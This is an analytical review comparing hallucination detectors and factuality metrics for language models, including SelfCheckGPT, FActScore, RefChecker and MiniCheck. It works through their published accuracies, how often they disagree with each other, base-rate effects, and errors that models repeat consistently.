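The judge with passages may also have benefited from using the same evidence as the annotators, Wikipedia. If a claim is true but missing from Wikipedia, the annotators label it "unsupported", and self-checking is marked wrong for accepting it when the model repeats it consistently. Min and colleagues checked 30 of ChatGPT's "unsupported" labels against the wider web and found that a tenth were wrong for this reason. If the same share of InstructGPT's labels were wrong, and the judge with passages had flagged all of those claims while self-checking had accepted them all, correcting the labels would bring both methods to a balanced accuracy of about 73%. Such a perfect split is unlikely, so shared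 evidence probably explains only part of the gap.

### A Wikipedia paragraph in place of the samples

Manakul and colleagues also tested the five SelfCheckGPT scoring methods with the first paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article in place of the 20 samples. The table shows how well each version's passage scores correlated with the human scores, and the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting major errors in the harder subset, where random guessing scores 29.7. All values are multiplied by 100.

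| Scoring method | Correlation, samples | Correlation, Wikipedia | Major errors, samples | Major errors, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 58.2 | 58.7 | 46.0 | 40.6 |
| Question answering | 61.1 | 57.3 | 40.1 | 45.4 |
| Rarest single word | 64.7 | 28.7 | 41.0 | 31.5 |
| NLI | 74.1 | 78.8 | 45.2 | 48.1 |
| Prompt | 78.3 | 85.9 | 53.2 | 65.3 |

The prompt version improved on both measures. Its score for major errors rose from a third of the way between guessing and a perfect score to about halfway. It also needed only one comparison per sentence instead of 20. With 238 passages, its gain in correlation is probably too large to be due to chance, but the smaller gain for NLI could be due to chance.

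The single-word version's score for major errors fell almost to the level of guessing because the method only counts words. Twenty samples contain thousands of words, so a word that rarely appears in them is a reasonable warning sign. But a single reference paragraph leaves out most of the words that a correct biography might use. A reference therefore helps only if the scoring method can tell whether the reference supports a sentence.

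The test also favoured checking against a reference. Manakul and colleagues chose their subjects from those with the longest opening paragraphs and used those same paragraphs as the evidence. Shorter paragraphs would have covered fewer of the true details in a biography. The method also did not have to search for evidence, which was the main source of mistakes for the ChatGPT judge in the FActScore study.

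### Whether fame explains the difference

Min and colleagues found self-checking much worse than retrieval, but they read Manakul and colleagues as finding the two close. They suggest that the results conflict because the people in the SelfCheckGPT dataset were better known.

Self-checking may work less well for very obscure people, whom the FActScore study deliberately included. A model with little information about someone may make the same guess in every sample, and if the samples repeat a stereotype about a name, comparing them can't reveal the mistake. Inst-LLaMA labeled the false claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian as true both with self-checking and without evidence.

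The error rates don't show whether the SelfCheckGPT dataset had easier or harder subjects than the FActScore dataset, although the same version of GPT-3, text-davinci-003, wrote both sets of biographies (Min and colleagues call it InstructGPT). People marked 73% of its sentences as inaccurate in the SelfCheckGPT dataset and 57.5% of its claims as unsupported or irrelevant in the FActScore dataset. An InstructGPT sentence contained about four claims. If the unsupported or irrelevant claims filled whole sentences, 57.5% of sentences would contain at least one. If they were scattered at random, about 97% would. The SelfCheckGPT figure falls between these two, so it is consistent with either easier or harder subjects.

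A direct test would compare self-checking with retrieval at each level of fame. Min and colleagues sorted their subjects into five levels but report only one self-checking score per model.

The FActScore and SelfCheckGPT studies also conflict less than they seem to. With BERTScore and question answering, samples worked about as well as Wikipedia. But the prompt version, which is closest to the FActScore method, did better with Wikipedia on every measure that Manakul and colleagues report. Both studies therefore favour the reference when a language model makes the comparison directly. They differ mainly in the size of the advantage, and they used different judges, units and scores, as well as differing in the people written about.

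### A different order when the model has a document

Hu and colleagues compared SelfCheckGPT and FActScore on the three tasks in their RefChecker data: answering from memory, from retrieved documents and from a clean document. They used ChatGPT as the judge for both older methods, which removes one difference between the earlier studies. The table gives the Pearson correlation, multiplied by 100, between each method's hallucination rate for a response and the rate from human labels.

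| Task | SelfCheckGPT | FActScore | RefChecker with Claude 2 and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 35.4 | 42.6 | 83.7 |
| With retrieved documents | 36.3 | 33.4 | 53.1 |
| With a clean document | 40.2 | 27.8 | 61.0 |

FActScore matched the human labels better when models answered from memory, and SelfCheckGPT did when they had a clean document. The document may help SelfCheckGPT because it is in the prompt each time the model is sampled. The samples then reflect its contents, so comparing the answer with them indirectly checks the answer against the document.

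The published accuracy figures give the opposite order. Here a response counts as hallucinated if the reference doesn't support at least one of its claims. SelfCheckGPT correctly classified 78.0% of responses from memory, compared with 66.4% for FActScore. With a clean document, FActScore was more accurate, at 69.4% compared with 62.2%. The counts below are the ones that fit the published accuracy and F1 scores.

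| Task and method | Hallucinated responses flagged | Clean responses accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory: SelfCheckGPT | 337 | 67 | 404 of 518 |
| From memory: FActScore | 259 | 85 | 344 of 518 |
| Clean document: SelfCheckGPT | 117 | 236 | 353 of 568 |
| Clean document: FActScore | 75 | 319 | 394 of 568 |

SelfCheckGPT caught more hallucinated responses than FActScore on both tasks but also raised more false alarms. Flagging more responses helped its accuracy when models answered from memory, because most of those responses contained a hallucination. When models were given a clean document, most responses had none, so FActScore benefited from flagging fewer. The results for RefChecker's configurations imply that between 74% and 78% of the responses from memory were hallucinated, so flagging all of them would have been about as accurate as SelfCheckGPT. Accuracy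 here mostly reflects how well the share of responses each method flagged happened to match the share that were hallucinated.

The correlations don't depend on a cut-off in this way, but they are uncertain. With about 520 responses, FActScore's seven-point lead on answers from memory could easily be chance. SelfCheckGPT's 12-point lead with a clean document is less likely to be chance. Both leads are less certain than they would be with that many independent responses, because the responses to each task came from only 100 prompts.

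The prompts were also unusually hard. For each task, Hu and colleagues started with 1,000 examples, used the open model Falcon to judge four models' answers, and kept the 100 examples with the most apparent hallucinations. The methods could rank differently on ordinary requests.

RefChecker's lead needs more caution because its developers ran the comparison. The version in the table used GPT-4 as its judge, while SelfCheckGPT and FActScore used the weaker ChatGPT. The annotators had also labelled triplets extracted by Claude 2, and this version of RefChecker used the same extractor, so it judged nearly the same units as they did, while FActScore divided the text differently. Hu and colleagues had less reason to favour either of the older methods, so the order of those two is more trustworthy than the size of RefChecker's lead.

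A second test avoids some of these problems. Hu and colleagues ran 15 versions of RefChecker on the SelfCheckGPT biographies, whose sentence labels were not based on triplets. The versions' correlations with those labels ranged from 73.5 to 87.7, and nine beat SelfCheckGPT's 78.3. The best score is close to the 85.9 that SelfCheckGPT's prompt version reached with a Wikipedia paragraph. These results give some support to the idea that having a reference helps, but six versions did worse than SelfCheckGPT, so a poor choice of models can cancel the advantage.

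### Annotators who see the metric's evidence

Annotators' verdicts can also agree more with one reference checker than with another. Abu Ahmad and colleagues compared OpenFActScore and VeriScore with human verdicts. They took 958 claims about 50 scientific concepts from paragraphs written by GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar. Each of five fields had two annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject, who first decided whether a claim was worth checking and then whether it was factual.

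| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 72% | 0.30 |
| VeriScore with the human verdicts | 69% | 0.27 |
| OpenFActScore with the human verdicts | 61% | 0.05 |

VeriScore agreed with the annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other, while OpenFActScore did little better than the 59% agreement expected by chance. But the annotators relied mainly on the web snippets that VeriScore had retrieved, and they also had the survey paper that OpenFActScore used as its source. Abu Ahmad and colleagues themselves warn that VeriScore's higher agreement may come from the shared snippets.

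An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose web snippets lead to the right verdict on 80 of 100 claims and the wrong one on 20. An annotator and a metric that both follow the snippets will agree on all 100 claims, though each is right about only 80. Now suppose a second metric uses a better source and is right about 90 claims, with mistakes unrelated to those in the snippets. It will agree with the annotator on only about 74 claims (72 that both get right and 2 that both get wrong), so it will look much worse than the first metric even though it is more accurate.

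In the study, some snippets came from social media and other sources of doubtful authority, so the evidence could have been misleading. OpenFActScore was not necessarily the better metric, though, because its source was a single survey paper, which may not mention a claim that is well established elsewhere. To determine which metric was better, annotators would need to search for their own evidence.

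Low agreement between the annotators further limits the study. Their kappa on factuality was 0.57 in the life sciences but only 0.06 in the arts and humanities, even though raw agreement there was 73%. A metric could score badly in that field because the annotators' agreement was barely above chance. Their kappa on which claims were worth checking was only 0.29. Each field also had only about 190 claims before the annotators set some aside, so the study is better evidence that the two metrics are not interchangeable than that either is accurate.

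### Larger comparisons from 2026

The three human-labelled comparisons of reference checking with self-checking all used models from 2023 or earlier. Newer models may repeat their mistakes more or less consistently, so a current comparison would be valuable. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) appears to offer one. It tested six detectors on 600 answers from four open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Self-consistency, based on five samples, had an AUROC of 0.638, compared with 0.454 for a method that retrieved outside evidence. If this holds, it would reverse the result on the FActScore biographies.

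The design doesn't support that conclusion. A program, not people, labeled the responses by matching them to answer keys, and it may have marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording. The retrieval method also scored nearly every answer at about 0.94, or unsupported, whether or not it was correct. A checker that does this probably has a problem with its evidence or its judge, so its result is weak evidence of how well reference checking performs when it works.

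Cherif also reversed the scores of three detectors, including the retrieval method, because they seemed to give higher scores to correct answers. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x, so the retrieval method's AUROC across all answers must have been 0.546 before the reversal lowered it to 0.454. Someone using the detector on unlabelled text could not tell which direction to choose.

Combining the three sets of questions causes another problem. The hallucination rate was 93% on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions (queries people typed into Google) and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. At these rates, about 87% of the pairs behind the overall AUROC contain answers from two different sets. A detector could get a good overall AUROC simply by giving low scores to multiple-choice answers.

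Results within each set are more informative. Self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.68 on TruthfulQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.62 and 0.61 for the reversed retrieval scores. Self-consistency reached 0.93 on the multiple-choice questions, but only 5 of those 200 answers were hallucinated.

OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, covers far more tasks and detectors, but none of the detectors uses evidence from an outside source. It can therefore compare SelfCheckGPT with other ways of measuring a model's uncertainty, but not with checking a reference. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, using reference answers as a guide.

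## How often factuality metrics agree with one another

The choice of metric would matter little if different metrics rated the same texts alike. Two studies from 2025 tested how far they agree. Kulkarni and colleagues compared metrics on dialogue and question answering, and Godbole and Jia, in *Verify with Caution*, compared models used to check whether a document supports a claim.

Neither study tested FActScore or SelfCheckGPT as a whole. Godbole and Jia's models perform only the judging step of a method like FActScore. Complete methods also split the text and find the evidence, so their results can differ for more reasons.

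### Two detectors with the same balanced accuracy

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 10% are false, and two detectors check them.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| True claims flagged, out of 900 | 360 | 90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Reported error rate | 45% | 15% |

Detectors A and B have the same balanced accuracy, but A flags 450 claims as errors and B flags 150. Most of the flagged claims are flagged by only one detector. Even if A flagged every claim that B did, they would share only 150 of 450 flagged claims, or a third. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share about 90 of 510, or 18%.

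The formula for the reported rate can be rearranged to show what balanced accuracy leaves out:

reported rate = false-alarm rate + (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × true rate

The difference in brackets equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, which is 0.5 for both detectors, so both halve the gap between any two models' error rates. If three models have true error rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, detector A gives 45%, 55% and 65%, and detector B gives 15%, 25% and 35%. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 1 but differ by 30 points for every model.

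A detector's reported rate is exactly right only when its misses and false alarms cancel out, which happens at

true rate = false-alarm rate / (false-alarm rate + miss rate)

Detector A's estimate of the error rate is correct when the true rate is 80%, and detector B's is correct when it is 20%. Each detector overestimates the error rate below that point and underestimates it above. This assumes that a detector's catch and false-alarm rates are the same for every model, which often isn't true in practice.

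### Six kinds of metric

Kulkarni and colleagues tested six kinds of metric. The simplest count the words a response shares with a reference, while others, such as K-BERTScore, compare meanings. The consistency scorer from the UniEval suite is a model trained to rate factual agreement. Q² generates questions from the response and checks whether the source gives the same answers. Critic is a classifier trained on dialogue. The researchers also tested an LLM judge, which they call GPT-4 although the model was GPT-4o mini, and an ensemble that combined five of the other scores.

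The labels came from two datasets, Begin and HaluEval. Begin contains three subsets of human-labelled replies from older dialogue systems. HaluEval contains correct responses alongside false ones that ChatGPT generated, so its labels depend partly on how its creators built it.

| Dataset | Critic | GPT-4 | Consistency | K-BERTScore | Q² | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU-DoG | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
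| Begin, TopicalChat | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Begin, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| **Average** | **0.67** | **0.74** | **0.50** | **0.65** | **0.68** | **0.72** |

GPT-4 had the highest average and the most consistent results. The ensemble's average was nearly as high, but its scores ranged from 0.96 on one dialogue dataset to 0.42 on another. Its performance on Wizard of Wikipedia was a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

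The columns use two different measures. The figures for Critic and GPT-4 are weighted F1 scores, which average the F1 for hallucinated and correct responses according to how common each is. The others are areas under the precision-recall curve. An appendix gives weighted F1 for every column, averaging 0.74 for GPT-4, 0.73 for the ensemble and 0.54 for the consistency scorer. Even this comparison favours the ensemble and the consistency scorer, because the researchers chose cut-offs for both that maximised weighted F1 on the same data.

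### A good score for flagging everything

The consistency scorer flagged 3,804 of the 3,805 TopicalChat replies. Because about 82% of the replies were hallucinated, this gave it an F1 of 0.90 for hallucinated replies and 0 for correct ones. Its average F1, weighted by the number of replies in each class, is 0.74, which is higher than the GPT-4 judge's 0.71.

Critic flagged 3,704 of the replies in this subset and also scored 0.74, which is no better than flagging every reply would have done, although Kulkarni and colleagues describe it as excelling on Begin. Its score of 0.83 on Wizard of Wikipedia is more convincing. Only 61% of the replies there were hallucinated, so flagging all of them would have scored about 0.46. Critic flagged just over half of the replies.

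The rule for choosing cut-offs partly explains why several metrics flagged everything. If a metric's scores carry little information and most replies are hallucinated, the cut-off with the best weighted F1 is often the one that flags every reply. Combining metrics didn't prevent this, since the ensemble also flagged all but one reply in both CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. Checking the dataset's base rate would have revealed the problem at once.

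Because they flagged nearly everything, the consistency scorer and K-BERTScore were also right about the same replies more than 80% of the time on these two subsets. Kulkarni and colleagues found weak or no correlation between the metrics' scores in most cases. On the Begin data, the consistency scorer had a moderate negative correlation with GPT-4. Wizard of Wikipedia was the only dataset on which several metrics clearly agreed.

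The researchers then had 37 open models, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, answer questions from TruthfulQA and write replies for a dialogue dataset called FaithDial. Nobody labelled these outputs, so this part of the study shows only whether the metrics agree with one another. The correlations were again weak.

Disagreement on this scale can change a study's conclusions. The GPT-4 judge's ratings showed less hallucination in larger models, but some K-BERTScore results got worse as models grew. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them low K-BERTScores but better scores from Critic and GPT-4. The metrics differ in whether a refusal counts as a failure, so better hallucination detection wouldn't make them agree on these models.

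Some findings depended less on the metric. By most measures, models hallucinated less after training to follow instructions. They also hallucinated less when they chose the most probable text than when they sampled words at random.

### Five checkers with similar scores

Godbole and Jia used LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people labelled whether a document supported a claim. They split one dataset, RAGTruth, into its four very different parts, for a total of 14 datasets. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three smaller models from the MiniCheck family, which was trained specifically to check claims against documents. Newer models have since replaced the two from OpenAI.

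The two best checkers had almost the same average balanced accuracy, 77.4% for MiniCheck-7B and 76.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. Splitting RAGTruth into four changes the figures to 76.7% and 76.9%, which reverses the ranking. Godbole and Jia measured how far the two checkers flagged the same claims by dividing the number both flagged by the number at least one flagged. This overlap was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. It tended to be lower where unsupported claims were rare. A developer who read the flagged claims to learn what a model gets wrong could therefore see quite different examples depending on the checker.

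GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck-7B had almost opposite error patterns on ExpertQA, a set of long answers to specialist questions. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck-7B accepted 53% and rejected 67%. Their balanced accuracies were 61% and 60%.

The results for TofuEval-MediaSum, which contains summaries of interviews by six systems, closely resemble the invented example above.

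| | GPT-4 Turbo | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims flagged | 41% | 63% |
| Supported claims flagged | 4% | 25% |
| Balanced accuracy | 68.5% | 68.8% |
| Average reported error rate | 11% | 32% |

According to the human labels, the average error rate was 19.5%. A checker estimates the error rate correctly when its misses and false alarms cancel out. By the formula for when this happens, the true rate would have to be about 6% for GPT-4 Turbo and about 40% for MiniCheck-RoBERTa. The actual rate was between the two, so GPT-4 Turbo reported too few errors and MiniCheck-RoBERTa reported too many.

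The discrepancy grows when a summary counts as unsupported if it contains any unsupported claim. For one of the six systems, people found at least one unsupported claim in 49% of summaries, but the figure was 19% using GPT-4 Turbo and 79% using MiniCheck-RoBERTa. Depending on which model they used, someone might conclude that the system needed little further work or that it was unusable.

The direction of the error also depends on the dataset. On Reveal, where 67% to 79% of each system's claims were unsupported, all five checkers underestimated the error rate for every system. On RAGTruth-MARCO, a question-answering set with error rates below 9%, all five overestimated it for every system. This fits the formula, since a checker can raise many false alarms when nearly all the claims are supported.

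Base rates are only part of the explanation, though. On RAGTruth-MARCO, people marked 0.6% of GPT-4's claims and 3.6% of Llama 2 70B's as unsupported, while GPT-4 Turbo, used as a checker, flagged 3.2% and 21.0%. It must therefore have flagged at least 18% of Llama's supported claims, but at most about 3% of GPT-4's. MiniCheck-7B showed the same pattern, flagging 4.3% and 26.2%, so the gap probably isn't just due to a bias towards text from a related model. A checker like this can rank two systems correctly but greatly exaggerate the difference between them.

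Godbole and Jia assume that the human labels are accurate. If annotators overlooked errors in Llama's answers, some of the apparent false alarms were correct. *Verifying the Verifiers* gives some reason to doubt the labels, because about 16% of its examples, drawn mostly from the same datasets, were mislabelled or ambiguous. Correcting or removing those examples dropped a seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck model from second to fifth place among nine checkers. Its score (the average F1 for supported and unsupported claims) rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but that of OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4.

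The researchers used four large language models to find suspicious labels and never searched for labels that only MiniCheck disputed, which may have helped larger models. They left those four models out of the ranking, but others that reason similarly could still have benefited. The new ranking is therefore not clearly the true one, although it does show how much the order can depend on a small share of the labels.

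### Biases that checkers share

Factuality checkers can agree with one another because they make the same mistakes. Godbole and Jia grouped claims by the share of each claim's adjacent word pairs that also appeared in the source document. All five checkers tended to reject supported claims that had little wording in common with the source and to accept unsupported claims that closely resembled it. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most copied wording.

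A factuality metric may pass a summary that copies a sentence but changes one important detail, and fail an accurate paraphrase. Wording may not be the only cause of these mistakes, since paraphrased claims may also require more inference. Either way, a model that rewrites its sources could appear less accurate than one that copies them.

Checkers can also miss support that is spread across a document. Checkers with a limited input length split the document into pieces and accept a claim if any piece supports it. If a claim combines a person's birthplace from the first page with their employer from the tenth, there may be no single piece that supports the whole claim.

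To isolate the effect of splitting documents, Godbole and Jia ran MiniCheck-7B on whole documents and then on pieces of about 500 words. On long documents from WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, it labeled 84% of supported claims as supported when given the whole document and 63% when given pieces. Splitting changed more verdicts from "supported" to "unsupported" when a claim's wording came from several pieces. For such claims, more than 10% of verdicts changed this way on 8 of 11 datasets. On each of the 11 datasets, fewer than 5% changed the other way.

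### When rankings agree but levels don't

Many researchers only need to know which model hallucinates less, and metrics often agree better on that than on error rates. For example, FActScore's two automatic estimators differed by 13 points in their scores for GPT-4, but their scores across thirteen sets of biographies had a correlation of 0.99.

This is what the formula predicts for detectors whose error rates stay roughly the same from one model to the next. It doesn't show that either estimator is accurate, because both used Wikipedia as their source and could reach the same wrong verdict where it is incomplete. A high correlation across a varied group of models is also little evidence that the estimators will agree on how to rank models with similar scores. For example, they put ChatGPT and GPT-4 in opposite orders.

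Godbole and Jia compared checkers' rankings of systems with rankings from human labels on eight datasets, each with six systems. For each pair of systems, they tested whether the error rates differed by more than chance would explain, first using the human labels and then using each checker. They counted a checker as wrong if it showed a difference where the labels showed none, or the reverse. On average, GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about 26% of pairs and MiniCheck-7B about 20%.

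Neither of these checkers reversed a significant difference. According to the paper, none of the checkers did, but its tables include one reversal, by MiniCheck-RoBERTa on RAGTruth-MARCO. Most of the mistakes were therefore about whether a difference existed. Someone who uses a checker to test a method for reducing hallucinations can miss a real improvement or find one that didn't happen.

The results depended heavily on how much the systems' error rates differed. In LFQA, a set of long answers, human-labelled error rates ranged from 7% to 79%. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings were correct for 14 of the 15 pairs of systems, and MiniCheck-7B's were correct for all 15. In TofuEval-MediaSum, human-labelled error rates were all between 18.6% and 20.4%, and no pair differed significantly, but GPT-4 Turbo's ratings showed significant differences in five of the 15 pairs.

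Metrics with similar balanced accuracy can still rank systems differently. The published rank correlations for six datasets imply that GPT-4 Turbo reversed 7 of 90 pairs of systems and MiniCheck-7B reversed 15. These counts include pairs whose differences could be due to chance. The comparisons are rough because each dataset has only six systems, and Godbole and Jia recommend collecting human labels for more.

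### Results with newer judges

Studies from 2026 find similar disagreements among much stronger models. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, 2026) tested eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as judges on 624 claims with citations. The claims came from one long report on 25 topics, into which the researchers had inserted errors and misleading citations. Each judge decided whether the cited page was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

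The judges' F1 scores on support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and their confidence intervals all overlapped. But the share of supported claims they wrongly rejected ranged from 18% to 47%. The counts below fit the published figures for the judges with the lowest and highest rejection rates.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims accepted, out of 115 | 94 | 61 |
| Unsupported claims accepted, out of 509 | 71 | 12 |
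| F1 for supported claims | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Kappa with the labels | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Reported share of unsupported claims | 74% | 88% |

The true share was 82%, so one judge was too lenient and the other too strict. Their F1 scores and kappas were almost the same, but their balanced accuracies were about 84% and 75%. The catch and false-alarm rates together would have shown all the differences between the judges, which no single summary score would have done.

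An overall pass rate can also be right by accident. The correct pass rate across the relevance and support questions combined was about 49%. GPT-5.4-mini passed 49.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 28.4%, but GPT-5.4-mini matched the correct rate only because it was too strict about relevance and too lenient about support.

Six language models proposed the labels, and a human reviewer checked every decision and settled the disagreements. Two of the eight judges were among those six models, which may have given them an advantage. The results also come from one report full of planted errors and may differ on ordinary text.

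*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) compared three models as judges of whether answers to questions about documents satisfied a list of assertions. This task is broader than detecting hallucinations, but it also requires many yes-or-no verdicts on the same text. Claude Opus 4.6 judged 63.5% of the assertions satisfied, GPT-5.4 Thinking 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.7%. Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.58 to 0.77.

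Most of this disagreement came from differences in strictness. Claude and Gemini disagreed on 22.0% of assertions, and their pass rates differed by 21.8 points. Claude must therefore have passed nearly everything Gemini passed, plus about 38% of the assertions Gemini failed. Judges that differ this way may still rank systems similarly, but their pass rates aren't comparable.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* comes closer to testing whole methods. It ran FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact on summaries written by people and by five recent models. All four gave the human summaries the highest average scores, by 0.04 to 0.13, but they did not all rank the same model first among the five. As in Godbole and Jia's study, the metrics agreed on a large difference but not on smaller ones.

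The four methods were more likely to agree in this test than they usually would be, because they all used GPT-5.4 and could check claims against both the original document and the web. No one labelled the individual claims, so the study can't show which method's error rates were most accurate. But a separate group of human raters found the human-written summaries more faithful, which supports the overall ranking.

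On one dataset, that ranking changed with the evidence. When the methods could use only the original document, human summaries of scientific papers averaged 0.689, below all five models, which scored between 0.724 and 0.752. The human writers had often added accurate background for general readers that was not in the paper, so the four methods could agree with one another and still penalise correct statements.

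Agreement also depends on whether the metrics are used to compare individual answers or models. In the scientific study by Abu Ahmad and colleagues, OpenFActScore and VeriScore scores for individual answers had a correlation of only 0.22 when the two metrics used different evidence. Yet GPT-4o-mini averaged higher than Perplexity's Sonar on both metrics, 0.66 to 0.58 on OpenFActScore and 0.73 to 0.55 on VeriScore. Averaging over 2,500 prompts can reveal a difference between models even when the metrics often disagree about individual answers.

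## Experiments on what each detector misses

When two detectors disagree about a text, their scores don't show which kinds of error each one misses, so some researchers have built test sets that each focus on one kind of error a detector might miss, such as mistakes that a model repeats or true statements in a misleading order. Most of these sets are artificial, so they are better evidence of what a detector can't catch than of how often such errors occur.

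### Mistakes that a model repeats

Consistency tests miss any error that turns up in every sample, like the claim that Berit Malvoy studied in Oslo. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are. They had nine open models answer trivia and science questions at temperature 0. Whenever an answer was wrong, they drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the wrong answer, and inconsistent if any differed.

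The models had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so, and so made up a growing share of the remaining errors. The sampling temperature of 0.5 probably raised the number of self-consistent errors, because samples vary less at 0.5 than at 1, the temperature Manakul and colleagues used for SelfCheckGPT.

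Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on each type of error, mixed with an equal number of correct answers. Some were probes, which are small classifiers trained on labelled answers to predict errors from a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the science questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
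|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's own estimate that the answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on the trivia questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the errors that Tan and colleagues selected for consistency, because it gives the lowest possible score to samples that all mean the same thing. A correct answer can't score lower than such an error, only tie with it, and a tie counts as half in an AUROC. The AUROC therefore can't exceed 0.5 if the detector uses the same samples and grouping as the selection did. Two of the eight published figures are slightly higher, so the samples or the grouping must have differed somewhat. Selecting by consistency also inflates the 0.88 for inconsistent errors, because each of those errors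 comes with at least one sample that disagrees.

The results for the other detectors are more informative because their scores were not used to sort the errors. Across four models and both sets of questions, AUROC was lower on self-consistent errors by 0.15 to 0.23 for word probability, 0.09 to 0.15 for the model's own estimate, and 0.08 to 0.18 for the probe trained on the other set. Switching to a detector that needs no samples therefore recovers only part of the lost accuracy.

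If self-consistent errors and other errors are compared with the same correct answers, a detector's AUROC on all errors is the average of its AUROCs on the two types, weighted by how common each type is. Semantic entropy's overall AUROC would be 0.78 if a quarter of the errors were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were. A detector could therefore become less accurate as models improve, if a larger share of their remaining errors is self-consistent.

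Reasoning before answering may have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves their parameters unchanged. Each model answered 1,171 mathematics and exam questions eight times in each mode. For every question with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the chance that two of them, picked at random, were the same:

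C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over the different wrong answers a

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is how many of them were a. If a model wrongly answers "12" four times and "15" twice, C is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 0.47.

The average C was higher with reasoning on in all ten pairings of a model and a question set. For the smaller model on one mathematics set, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The difference remained when Althoubi included only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. A consistency test is therefore less likely to reveal a mistake made with reasoning on. But reasoning also made mistakes rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average.

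A model's samples can agree strongly and still often be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed samples that graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 for each question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of the full model's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them. These error rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because the models are older, the questions are unusually hard, and, as Ding notes, a few of the answer keys may be wrong.

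### Errors that survive rephrasing

A consistency test repeats the same prompt, so it can't show whether the model would have answered correctly if someone had worded the question differently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B up to 30 paraphrases of each question, with several instructions and sampling settings. If a model never answered correctly and never expressed doubt, they called the error a confabulation. (Farquhar and colleagues use the same word for nearly the opposite, a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily from sample to sample.)

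These persistent errors made up 36% of the wrongly answered questions without an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know". Adding that instruction reduced the share to 4%, mostly because the models then expressed doubt about the rest. Seven detectors based on uncertainty, including SelfCheckGPT, missed on average 34% of the persistent errors without the instruction and 50% with it. The errors that remained with the instruction were ones the models asserted even when they could easily have expressed doubt. Results varied widely between detectors, and those using internal states did best.

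The seven detectors gave their highest average scores to questions in the "expressed uncertainty" category. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure, because expressing uncertainty is not hallucinating. But a question was put in this category if the model expressed uncertainty under at least one test condition and answered correctly under none. The answer a detector scored could therefore have been a confident mistake, which would have been correct to flag.

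### Checking with a second model

To catch self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues gave the question and answer to a second model, trained another probe on that model's hidden states and combined the two probes' scores:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

With the weight λ chosen on separate validation data, using a second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in Llama's science answers from 0.73 to 0.83. A second model can help because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

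Much of the improvement may come from using a larger model, which may encode more of the answers. In one test on Qwen2.5 7B's answers, its own probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the score only to 0.836. With the 72-billion-parameter version, the score reached 0.869, but the best λ was 1, so the 7B model's own probe got no weight.

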